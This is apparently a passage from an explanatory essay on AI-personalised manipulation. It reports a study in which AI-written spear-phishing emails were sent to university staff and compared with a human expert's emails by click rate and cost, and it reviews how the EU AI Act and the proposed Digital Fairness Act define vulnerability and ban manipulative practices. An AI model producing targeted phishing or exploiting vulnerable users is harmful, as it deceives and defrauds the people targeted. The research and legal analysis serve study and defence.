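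More information didn't produce better targeting. For the employees with the most public information, the gain was only 0.7 points. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI repeated fewer specific details when it had more material, which may have made its emails vaguer. These employees may also have been more careful.

A person with the same information did much better than the AI. A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 employees, and 24 of the 99 emails that arrived got a click. Each AI email took about 45 seconds and cost roughly three cents. The AI used open-weight models small enough to run on one graphics card, so today's strongest models might come closer to the human result.

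Even the human result doesn't isolate the value of personal facts. The human-written generic email was adapted from a template in the university's earlier training, which some staff may have recognised. Nobody tested the best generic email the same researcher could have written, and in the smaller experiment the expert's single email worked well on a whole group. Staff had also received a warning that phishing tests were coming, which probably lowered every click rate.

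Personal facts meet the conditions for targeting more easily than biases do. People obviously differ in where they work and what they work on. These facts usually last for months or years, and an attacker can often find them on a web page. An email about a chemist's grant application is convincing only to her, so an email sent to many people has to be vaguer. If she clicks, that doesn't show she is unusually vulnerable, since most of her colleagues might click on an email that fitted their own work equally well.

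This may also explain why similar facts added so little to political persuasion. A fraudster has to convince the chemist that he knows her, but a chatbot can argue for renewable energy without appearing to know the user.

### How the law describes vulnerability

European law also defines vulnerability mostly by people's characteristics and circumstances. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A court could establish a person's age, disability or situation without testing how they reason.

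The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on the ban add that a temporary situation such as unemployment or heavy debt can count as a vulnerability, but that loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. A lonely user of a companion app would have to rely on a separate part of Article 5, which bans harmful manipulation whether or not the victim belongs to a vulnerable group.

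The Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), current rules define vulnerable consumers by "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The proposal replaces infirmity with disability and adds any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. That might cover bereavement but probably not an ordinary bad evening. Of the criteria in either version, credulity comes closest to describing how someone reasons.

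The proposal would ban harmful personalised pricing based on profiling, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out. If a shop's software learned to charge certain people more without labelling them as vulnerable, the shop might therefore argue that it didn't know they were. For adverts, the proposal would ban profiling minors and using sensitive data such as health records. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposal doesn't include it.

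Another article would ban traders from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban doesn't depend on profiling or on who the consumer is, so it could cover a companion app that uses the same manipulative farewell on everyone.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question whether it will protect consumers effectively. They single out AI agents and personalised prices as needing a closer look. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and its rules would not apply until 12 months after it entered into force.
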